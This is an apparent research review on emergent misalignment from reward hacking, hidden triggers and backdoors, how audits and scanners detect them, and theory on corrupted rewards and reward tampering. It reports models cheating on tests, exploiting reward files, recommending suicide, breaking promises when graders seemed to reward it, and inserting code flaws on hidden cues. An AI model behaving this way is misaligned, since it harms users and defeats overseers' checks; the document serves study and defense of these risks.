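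| Taylor and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Imitation of 1,073 harmless cheats | Tried in 94% of chess games | Present, usually less than after insecure code |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Rewards, with hints, documents or both | Frequent | 4–15% averaged over six tests, mostly from one or two |
| MATS fellows | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5 | Rewards alone | Frequent, more so in GPT-OSS | About 0–1% |

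Published results may overstate the risk. A reader of the MATS results commented that several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment by rewarding cheating had failed and were never published. Nobody can check how many there were, but researchers have less reason to write a paper when they look for a striking effect and don't find it.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that some models are more susceptible than others. The MATS fellows doubt that this is the main reason, because both their models did become broadly misaligned after imitating harmful examples. But a model that is vulnerable to imitation training could still resist becoming misaligned through rewards. GPT-OSS-120B is the only model that both the UK institute and the MATS fellows trained with rewards, and their results for it nearly agree. The institute found only a minimal increase in misalignment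 when the instructions described the loopholes, and a decrease when it combined the instructions with the invented documents.

Olmo and GPT-OSS also started at different stages of training. OpenAI had finished training GPT-OSS, including its safety training, while the institute used versions of Olmo from earlier stages. And 6% may not be a low score for the larger Olmo model. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code, the standard method for producing emergent misalignment, its average rose by only about four percentage points, though the same method had a dramatic effect on GPT-4o. Learning to cheat for rewards seems to have affected this Olmo model about as much as the insecure code did.

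Documents about cheating are another possible cause. They might teach a model to see reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to dangerous AI, so that learning to cheat brings out the other traits of such an AI. The institute's results give this some support, because training on the invented documents made the larger Olmo model and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned even before any rewards. But several models that never trained on those documents also became somewhat misaligned after learning to cheat, so the documents aren't necessary. They also make the results harder to interpret, because some of the misalignment in those runs came from training on text about cheating rather than from learning to cheat.

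The MATS fellows suggest that the variety of tricks protected their models. Repeating the same few tricks might give a model the self-image of a cheat, whereas needing a different trick for each task might only teach it techniques. Taylor and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because GPT-4.1 became broadly misaligned only when the training examples covered many kinds of task. Both could be true, because a model can encounter many different loopholes within programming alone.

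Programming itself may be the important factor. Cheating on programming tasks produced almost no broad misalignment in Wang's experiments, in the programming part of Taylor's data or in the MATS models. On the persona view, a fudged test is weak evidence of malice, since many decent but lazy programmers would fudge one. Advice that could injure someone is much stronger evidence. This would explain why rewarding wrong advice did more damage than rewarding altered tests, but not why Olmo became willing to frame colleagues.

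### Learning only from one's own answers

In reinforcement learning, a model learns mainly from answers it has written itself, which researchers call on-policy training. A behavior that never appears can't earn a reward. If a model gives some kind of malicious answer with probability $p$, the chance that at least one appears among $N$ answers is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If the probability $p$ that a model writes a malicious answer is one in a million, a run of 100,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of containing one. But developers who fine-tune a model on 6,000 malicious examples expose it to all of them, regardless of what it would have written itself.

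Safety training could therefore protect a model by making harmful answers too rare to reinforce. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a test of this idea on 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three environments where they could exploit the reward at a user's expense. In one environment, the larger chat models showed little or no harmful exploitation. Two pretrained models with about seven billion parameters and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, which suggests that safety training, not size, protected the larger chat models.

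Wang's experiments also suggest that safety training protects a model much more when it learns from its own answers than when someone else supplies them. When o3-mini earned rewards for wrong answers, a version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. Safety training made no clear difference when GPT-4o learned to imitate wrong answers.

However, it is not a reliable barrier. The ordinary o3-mini still became somewhat misaligned, and in another of the three environments, larger models exploited users more than smaller ones. The researchers traced this reversal to details such as the model's assigned role and hints that it could game the task. Most standard safety tests failed to predict which models would become harmful. The formula also covers only behavior that the reward directly favors, whereas emergent misalignment can involve behavior that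 never appeared during training.

On-policy training with rewards might make broad corruption less likely but make the bad habits it does produce harder to remove. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that exploits spread to new tasks in limited ways, and that a second model could pick them up by imitating the first. In several cases, the exploits persisted longer in models that had learned them through rewards than in models that had copied them.

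### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing studies changed several things at once, so comparing them can't show which one matters. In a better experiment, researchers would start with one model whose developers have published intermediate versions, as Olmo 3's have, and take copies from before and after safety training. They would first train half the copies from each stage on documents about cheating and the other half on unrelated documents of the same length. They would then expose some copies to three loopholes during training and others to thirty. Every combination would also need a comparison model trained with the loopholes closed.

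The most informative step would be to save the cheating answers that each model wrote during training, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them. If the copy became broadly misaligned and the model that wrote the answers did not, the training method would be responsible, since both learned from the same cheats. If neither became broadly misaligned, the cheats were probably too harmless to change a model's character. Repeating the experiment with rewards for bad advice would show whether programming is a special case.

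Each combination would need several runs because results can vary by chance. Two of the institute's runs with the smaller Olmo model differed only in their random starting point, but one model framed a colleague 65% of the time and the other 39%. Four choices with two options each (safety training, documents, number of loopholes and training method) give 16 combinations, so five runs of each would produce 80 models, not counting the comparisons. That would be expensive, but a large company could easily afford it. The experiment would also need a model known to be susceptible, since otherwise finding no bad behavior would prove little.

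### Seeking reward without wanting harm

A model that cheats whenever it can may still have no goal of harming anyone. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would score well and acts on it.

Reward hacking and reward seeking can each occur without the other. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program in a boat-racing game that steered its boat in circles, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, instead of racing. The program was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A language model, on the other hand, might notice that it could fake a test result, decide that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem honestly. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and it behaves as intended only because it expects to be graded.

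Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure this tendency. They take two copies of a model and train them on invented documents that imply opposite facts. The first copy learns that graders like a certain feature $f$, such as a compact way of writing loops in code, while the model's developer prefers the opposite. The second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

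$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $G_f$ means the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the developer prefers its opposite. If the first copy uses the compact loops 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 points and the model mostly follows the grader. A model that follows its developer has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero.

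Højmark and colleagues applied the measure to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. One late version, asked for a random odd number, answered 4 after reading a stray note suggesting that a grader wanted even numbers.

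The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish its task without it. Late in the run, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded than it had earlier. If values are defined as stable tendencies, this model's honesty hardly counted as a value.

Evidence from outside OpenAI is mixed. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 to hack their rewards. The GPT-OSS version had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, while Kimi's gap changed far less. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its training on checkable rewards and found no such effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too limited to produce one.

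Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why traits like this spread, using a framework that measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. A separate toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A small example gives the idea. Suppose that training divides its time equally among $N$ environments and that each has its own trick. Every success multiplies the weight of the strategy behind it. Seeking reward works in all the environments, so its weight grows by a factor of $e^{g}$ over the whole run, while each trick works in only one and grows by $e^{g/N}$. If their starting weights are $p_{\text{seek}}$ and $p_{\text{trick}}$, the ratio at the end is

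$$\frac{w_{\text{seek}}}{w_{\text{trick}}}=\frac{p_{\text{seek}}}{p_{\text{trick}}}\;e^{\,g(1-1/N)}$$

If each trick starts out 100 times as common as seeking reward and $g$ is 6, then with one environment the trick stays 100 times as common. With two environments, each trick is about five times as common as seeking reward, and with ten, seeking reward is about twice as common as each trick. In the model from *Physics of RL*, a habit of thinking about reward can also win even if it starts out very rare, provided that training is varied enough.

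The MATS results fit this prediction only partly. After varied training, both models sought reward more often, but mainly on tasks that were close to programming or had obvious scoring. In a maze task, they could have searched the computer for the file that calculated their reward. They rarely looked, but they exploited the file the few times they found it. The fellows concluded that the models had learned a collection of tricks and only a slight general drive to use them.

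None of this amounts to inverted values. Højmark and colleagues' method suggests how to tell the difference, if we use harmful advice as the feature instead of a coding style and compare what three kinds of model would do.

| Model | If it believes graders reward sound advice | If it believes graders reward harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Has good values | Sound advice | Sound advice |
| Seeks reward | Sound advice | Harmful advice |
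| Has inverted values | Harmful advice | Harmful advice |

The reward-seeker has a large gap. The other two models have gaps near zero, but the one with inverted values gives harmful advice whichever belief it holds. The honesty tests are the closest anyone has come to running this experiment, and they suggest that the late version of o3 belongs in the middle row. OpenAI also looked for a misaligned persona in a model that often reasoned about how graders would judge it, and found none, even when the model did something wrong.

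If the reward were reversed to favor harmful answers, a reward-seeker could work out what the grader now rewarded and supply it without losing any skill. It might change faster than a model with settled good values, which would keep giving sound advice until training had gradually removed the habit. But the reward-seeker would also be less attached to its new behavior, and might return to sound advice once it believed that graders rewarded it again.

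## Whether a reversal would be noticed

Several of the LessWrong commenters expected developers to notice a reversed system and switch it off. How likely that is depends on where the bad behavior appears. It might show in nearly every answer. It might leave the model fluent and its test scores almost unchanged, so only someone who asked the right questions would find it. Or it might appear only when a prompt contains a particular cue, in which case the model could pass every test its developers thought to run.

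### When every answer shows it

OpenAI's reversed GPT-2 model wrote explicit text whatever the prompt, but the team found out only after training had ended. Anyone who read a few samples during the run would have spotted the problem.

Reading a sample of a model's answers works well when bad answers are common. At the insecure-code model's rate of 20%, someone who read ten answers would see at least one bad one 89% of the time. At a rate of 0.4%, someone who read a hundred would see one only 33% of the time. If none of 800 answers is bad, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.37%, but only for prompts like the ones in the sample.

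The reader also has to recognize a bad answer. Explicit text is obvious, whereas a slightly wrong dose of medicine is not.

Betley and colleagues used a more sensitive measure. They offered a 32-billion-parameter coding model a harmless reply and a harmful one, and tracked the probability it gave to the harmful reply during fine-tuning. After about 40 training steps, that probability kept rising in models trained on insecure code but leveled off or fell in those trained on secure code. The method can show a trend while bad answers are still rare, but someone has to think of the harmful reply in advance.

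### When the scores stay high

Most benchmarks measure ability, which a reversal may hardly affect, so a developer who looked only at those scores might not notice one. Puri and Prakash's reversed reward models lost only about five points on a standard test, and the models that Liu's team rewarded for harmful answers did arithmetic as well as before.

OpenAI had a fault of this kind in a version of GPT-4o that it used for internal evaluations and had trained to answer every request, without the usual safety training. When Wang and colleagues gave the model their 44 questions, 7% of its answers were misaligned. About half of those recommended suicide to someone who had asked how to handle a problem in their life. Nobody had known about this behavior. The bad answers fell in a few narrow areas, so the model wasn't broadly misaligned. Ordinary questions about personal problems exposed the dangerous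 advice, which is a good argument for including such questions in tests.

Researchers can also look inside the model. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang's team found in GPT-4o rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one, so it separated the two groups without error. Measuring some of the most relevant features on a single prompt was enough to tell the two groups apart. But the team had found the feature partly by comparing these same models, so a fair test of its accuracy would need models that weren't used to choose it.

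The feature also gave earlier warnings than the questions did. It became more active when only 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, while the model still gave no misaligned answers. It was also more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, which also gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy case because they already knew what misbehavior to look for and compared a model before and after a short round of fine-tuning. A full training run changes far more, so a persona feature might not stand out. Their search did partly work without knowing what misbehavior to look for. When they looked only at the model's activity on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that had increased most, though someone would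 then have had to work out which of the 100 mattered. Vetter and colleagues note that their own version of the method detects changes in features the model already had but misses new ones that form during fine-tuning.

### When it takes a cue

Betley and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning can produce a model that is misaligned only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a specific word. An attacker usually plants this kind of backdoor, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that something very similar can happen by accident.

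Researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary, helpful chat, as a company might do without knowing that some of its data was bad. They then asked the eight standard questions twice, once as usual and once with a cue that made the prompt resemble the bad training data. For most of the models in the table, the cue was a request to format the answer like code. For the last model, it was wording that resembled a teacher's request.

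| Training | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users had asked for | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

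With the cue, the models behaved as badly on unrelated subjects as ordinary emergently misaligned models do. Even 5% insecure code caused some misalignment when the cue was present. Wang's team needed 75% to see mild misalignment, but they tested without cues. The toxic persona feature they tracked also rose at 5%, which may have reflected misalignment that would appear only with a cue. This is only a guess, because the two teams mixed in different kinds of good data.

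The last row qualifies one of the best-known results about emergent misalignment. In the original study, models fine-tuned on data in which users explicitly asked for insecure code did not seem misaligned. But GPT-4.1 trained this way is misaligned when a question resembles those requests, though GPT-4o rarely is (0.3%).

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be innocuous. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It also did as well as unmodified GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. The insecure-code model in the original study had scored only 47.4% on that test. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the recipe-trained model's answers were misaligned.

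The researchers suggest that a model can reduce its training loss either by changing its behavior in general or by changing it only in certain contexts. Good data counteracts the general change because it shows the model behaving well on ordinary prompts, but it has much less effect on the contextual change because few of its prompts resemble those in the bad examples.

A rare cue is easier to miss in testing than in use. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the cue, and a quarter of the answers to those prompts are harmful. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has only a 22% chance of producing even one harmful answer. A product with a million daily conversations would produce about 250 harmful answers a day. Users might therefore be the first to notice, if they could tell that the advice was bad.

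All these models learned from written examples, and Dubiński's team didn't test reinforcement learning. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to hack its rewards and then received safety training. Its misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

A flipped sign in the main training code would reverse the reward on every prompt, so the damage would probably be visible without a special trigger. A fault in one of several graders seems more likely to produce a reversal that appears only on some tasks, since the model could learn to recognize the kind of task that grader scores.

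### Why the training data may look innocent

Checking the training data can't reveal a flipped sign, because the data is correct and the fault is in the code. It can also miss bad data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues warn in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that companies that let customers fine-tune their models can find it hard to foresee broad misalignment from the customer's data alone. For example, a reviewer looking for violent or hateful text would find none in 6,000 samples of insecure code.

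Fine-tuning data can make a model misaligned without containing any sentences. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sequences of numbers written by a model that had been told to be evil, with those instructions removed from the data. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to questions in words, most often when the questions were formatted like the training data. Numbers written by an ordinary GPT-4o had almost no such effect. A careful reviewer might have noticed that 666 and 911 came up often, but would probably not have predicted the misaligned answers.

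In some datasets, each example is harmless and only the combination does damage. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and others, describes a version of GPT-4.1 trained on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 distinctively formatted answers to personal questions. One answer named Wagner as a favorite composer, and the 90 answers together fitted Adolf Hitler. When the format was present, the model took on Hitler's character and became misaligned on other subjects, but otherwise it called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. Dubiński and colleagues trained their own versions, which gave Hitler's name 31% of the time and misaligned answers 11% of the time when the format was present. The team found nothing unusual without it.

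The cue may also be missing from the training data. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model trained to insert security flaws into code when it inferred that it was working alongside other AI agents. The model was tested on five kinds of cue left out of its training data. After training on a wide range of other cues, it inserted flaws 97.6% of the time according to one automatic checker and 66% according to another. After training on a narrow range, the first checker's figure was only 18.5%. The wider dataset was also larger, which may explain part of the difference.

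In an inductive backdoor, the model infers the trigger, the behavior or both by generalizing from its training data. The possibility closest to inverted values involves a character who is a hero in one story and a villain in another. A model trained only on the hero's good conduct might adopt the villain's aims when a prompt suggests the other story. Because every training example would show good behavior, a reviewer would find nothing to object to.

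### Searching for a hidden condition

Developers who don't know the cue can search for it by talking to the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI investigator does this. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors and trained it not to admit to the behavior. The behaviors ranged from flattery to a preference for Russia's interests. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

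With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best extra tool, which had a second AI model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The average across all tools was only 22.2% for the hardest models to investigate, which had learned from example conversations and then received penalties for confessing.

The investigator reliably found behaviors that appeared in ordinary conversation, such as flattery, but had more trouble with behaviors that appeared only under certain conditions. One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, and the investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with it. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on which of two versions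 of the model it tested. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best prompting tools. One tool that pushed models toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models confessed to misconduct they hadn't committed. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it had a hidden behavior. None of the 14 behaviors was a general wish to harm people. A stronger investigator might find more of the hidden behaviors.

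Other methods look specifically for backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research toward a scanner for open-weight models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was less reliable on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, reconstructing a working trigger for most but not all of them. This weakness matters for detecting a reversal because harmful advice varies at least as much as insecure code does.

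Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 21%, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. If the rate were 1% and one in 1,000 downloadable models had a backdoor, scanning 1,000 models would produce about ten false alarms and detect at most one backdoored model. Any flagged model would then have only about an 8% chance of being backdoored.

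False-alarm rates can also depend on how developers trained the clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines changes in a network's parameters. The detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained in smaller steps than the others. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test.

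Microsoft's scanner works by getting a model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorized, which makes it a poor fit for misalignment that nobody planted. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid this requirement. They take a clean model and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the cue, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. For any new prompt $x$, they add up the remaining differences over the network's layers:

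$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{clean}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the internal activity at layer $\ell$. A high score suggests that the suspect model is doing something on this prompt that it doesn't do on ordinary ones. Prompts that resemble the cue also tend to score high, so an investigator can get close to the cue without guessing it exactly.

For each of eight backdoored models, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this score. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. One of the models became inappropriately romantic with users who revealed that they were emotionally vulnerable, and its ranking scored 0.75. These figures measure how well the method directs an investigator's attention, not what share of bad models it would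 catch or what share of clean ones it would wrongly flag. The researchers had also added a few groups related to the cues, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain some.

A developer can also try to catch the model when it starts to misbehave, without first finding the cue. Researchers measure such detectors by the chance that a triggered prompt scores higher than an ordinary one, which is 50% for random guessing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple detectors of internal activity that scored above 99% on this measure for deliberately backdoored models, even without examples of the trigger.

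Detection is less consistent on harder cues. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every method tested detected a simple trigger well once the model had learned it thoroughly. When the trigger was biographical information about the user, two common detectors did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect. A model that harmed only people who seemed ill or alone would be responding to this harder kind of cue.

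## What can be guaranteed when the reward may be false

A developer can run every available test and still miss a reversal of an AI's values. Theorists instead suppose that some of the reward is false and ask what a learner can still be sure of achieving. The answer depends almost entirely on what they assume about the errors.

### A true reward and an observed one

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem a precise form. In the usual theory, an agent takes actions that move it between states of the world, and each state $s$ has a reward. Their corrupt reward Markov decision process has two rewards for each state. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ measures what the designers want, and the observed reward $\hat R(s)$ is the number the agent receives. A corruption function $C_s$ connects them:

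$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

Rewards run from 0 to 1. In states without corruption, $C_s$ returns the true reward. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. A sign flip corresponds to $C_s(x)=1-x$ in every state.

They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew all the facts. Their first theorem shows that if the true reward and the corruption could be anything, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

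The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function turns $x$ into $C_s(1-x)$. The two changes cancel, so the agent observes exactly the same rewards in both worlds:

| World | Shower, observed | Shower, true | Cleaning, observed | Cleaning, true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensor works | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor reversed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

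A robot that chooses the shower with probability $p$ earns $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second. Because the readings are identical, experience can't help it choose $p$. Tossing a coin guarantees one half, and any other rule does worse in one of the two worlds. Armstrong and Mindermann also used two canceling negations to prove that we can't tell a goal from its opposite by observing behavior.

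Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent can fail even if it treats the reward as evidence of what people want, instead of as the thing to maximize. This can happen even when only a few states are corrupt, many states are good, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. The agent still can't learn which rewards are false, so after exploring every state it settles on the one that seems best. That state is the worst one in some world consistent with everything the agent has seen. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average regret can reach 0.99 out of 1.

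### Asking about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, so it has nothing to check a false reading against. To avoid this problem, the agent can learn about a state from somewhere else, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether it should be in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback.

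Suppose that observations from at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory where its makers check it, or from more than $2q$ different states. If $q = 3$, observations from seven states are enough, because at least four are correct and form a majority. If the agent has observations from only two states and one may be corrupt, it can trust them when they agree but can't tell which is wrong when they disagree.

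Everitt's team judged that careful human evaluations and stories about human conduct could meet these conditions in realistic settings, since a person can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. But an agent that learns by watching someone act gets evidence mainly about nearby states, so a faulty camera could still mislead it.

The theorem assumes that an error depends on where the observation is made, which is true of a broken sensor but not of a mistake that all the observers share. OpenAI's hurried labelers, for example, came to prefer copied sentences, and asking seven of them instead of one would only have confirmed the preference. The reports also have to stay separate until someone compares them. A sign error after the vote reverses the result no matter how many honest people took part.

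### Choosing at random among good options

The second remedy, which needs no extra data, is for the agent to pick at random among the options that score well instead of taking the top one. Jessica Taylor proposed this in 2016 and called such an agent a quantilizer. A false score does the most damage when it is the highest, because a maximizer picks the option with the highest score.

Suppose 100 options have observed scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. All the scores are accurate except the highest, whose true value is 0.

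| Rule | Options it picks from | Average true reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Take the highest score | 1 | 0 |
| Pick at random from scores of at least 0.98 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Pick at random from scores of at least 0.90 | 11 | 0.86 |
| Pick at random from scores of at least 0.50 | 51 | 0.73 |
| Pick at random from everything | 100 | 0.50 |

A high threshold gives the false option a large share of the picks, and a low one lets in too many poor options. Suppose that at most $q$ of $N$ options are false and that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of them score $\delta$ or more. At worst, all the false options are above the threshold and are worth nothing, so the average true reward is at least

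$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

This is largest when $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/N}$, where it equals $\big(1-\sqrt{q/N}\big)^2$. With one false option in 100, the best threshold is 0.9 and the guarantee is 0.81, whichever option is false. The guarantee is 0.94 if one option in 1,000 is false, 0.47 if a tenth are false, and 0.09 if half are.

Everitt and colleagues tried this on a grid of 25 squares, one of which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard learning algorithm spent nearly all its time on that square. It observed an average reward of 0.92 and earned a true reward of about 0.01. When the grid had four good squares, quantilizers earned between 0.67 and 0.77 on average, depending on the threshold. With only one good square, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38. Results varied widely between runs because a quantilizer that happens to pick the false square stays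 there.

The standard algorithm also took random actions a tenth of the time, but this didn't help. Random actions protect an agent only if most of them lead somewhere good. A quantilizer instead chooses among the places themselves, regardless of how many routes lead to each.

A simple quantilizer has to visit every state before it chooses. A language model can't try every possible answer, and Everitt's team describes the more general quantilizer as unsuitable for practical use. Quantilizing also does little against a full reversal. If each of the 100 true values were one minus its observed score, the options scoring at least 0.9 would be worth at most 0.1.

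### Judging plans by the current reward

An agent that acts in the world may also create errors, for example by rewriting the program that computes its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the main remedy to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function installed at time $t$. An agent choosing a plan at time $k$ could add up either of these:

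$$\text{ordinary agent: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad\text{current-reward agent: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The ordinary agent gains by installing a function that gives the maximum reward for everything. The other agent scores that future with its present function, so it gains nothing from the change itself. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes such an agent, which simulates the outcome of each plan and evaluates it with its current or initial reward function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved a related result, that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only when its present function rates the change as a strict improvement. Yudkowsky's objection to the decoy relies on the same logic, since his AGI uses its present values to judge a successor.

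This is reassuring only if the current reward is right. The 2019 paper gives a small example where it is wrong. An agent in a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but they mistakenly installed a reward for rocks. The agent gets the correct reward if it passes the user's square, but it can also change its own reward by stepping on other squares.

An ordinary agent changes its reward to count both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything. A current-reward agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behavior walks around the user and collects rocks. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls this foresight "realistic". A third agent plans as if its present reward would govern all its future actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or seek out the other squares, so the user corrects it on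 its way and it collects diamonds.

Of the last two agents, the one with foresight protects a reversed reward from the people who could fix it. The one without foresight lets them fix it, but does nothing to protect a good reward from accidents. Its indifference depends on the assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only states of the world. An agent that could win people's trust by showing them a changed reward function would have a reason to change it.

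Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat human feedback as evidence about a fixed, unknown reward. Such an agent has a reason to seek corrections, but it might seek them too forcefully, for instance by interrogating the user. Its designers also have to give it a correct account of how feedback relates to what people want. Another version pursues the reward that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, so it gains nothing by influencing them. None of these designs helps the designers determine what reward to specify.

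### Approval for actions the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned decoupled feedback into a training method. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and is trained only on that rating. The supervisor rates how desirable an action is, including its later consequences, so the agent never has to plan for future ratings.

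Suppose an agent can either work or tamper with its ratings. The supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent then receives.

| Training | Average rating for working | Average rating for tampering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervisor rates the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled, agent tampers half the time | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled, but tampering raises only its own rating; agent tampers half the time | 1 | 5 |
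| The same, but the agent tampers 5% of the time | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, tampering inflates both ratings equally, because the rated action has nothing to do with the action taken. Working keeps its lead of one point. Uesato's team proved this in general. If $k$ is the rated action, $\delta(k)$ its honest rating and $c$ the amount that tampering adds, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

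The final factor is always zero, because raising the probability of some actions lowers the probability of others by the same total. Only the honest ratings affect the average update.

The third row breaks the proof's assumption that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method could still work if actions that break it are rare enough, as in the last row. A sign flip also breaks the assumption, because it multiplies ratings instead of adding to them. If tampering reversed the sign of every rating and the agent tampered with probability $p$, the average differences between honest ratings would be multiplied by $1-2p$. Training would still favor actions with higher honest ratings as long as $p$ stayed below one half.

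They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent had to collect apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, and the agent could push the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (two algorithms) | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
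| Decoupled approval (the same two) | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Secure reward that the agent can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

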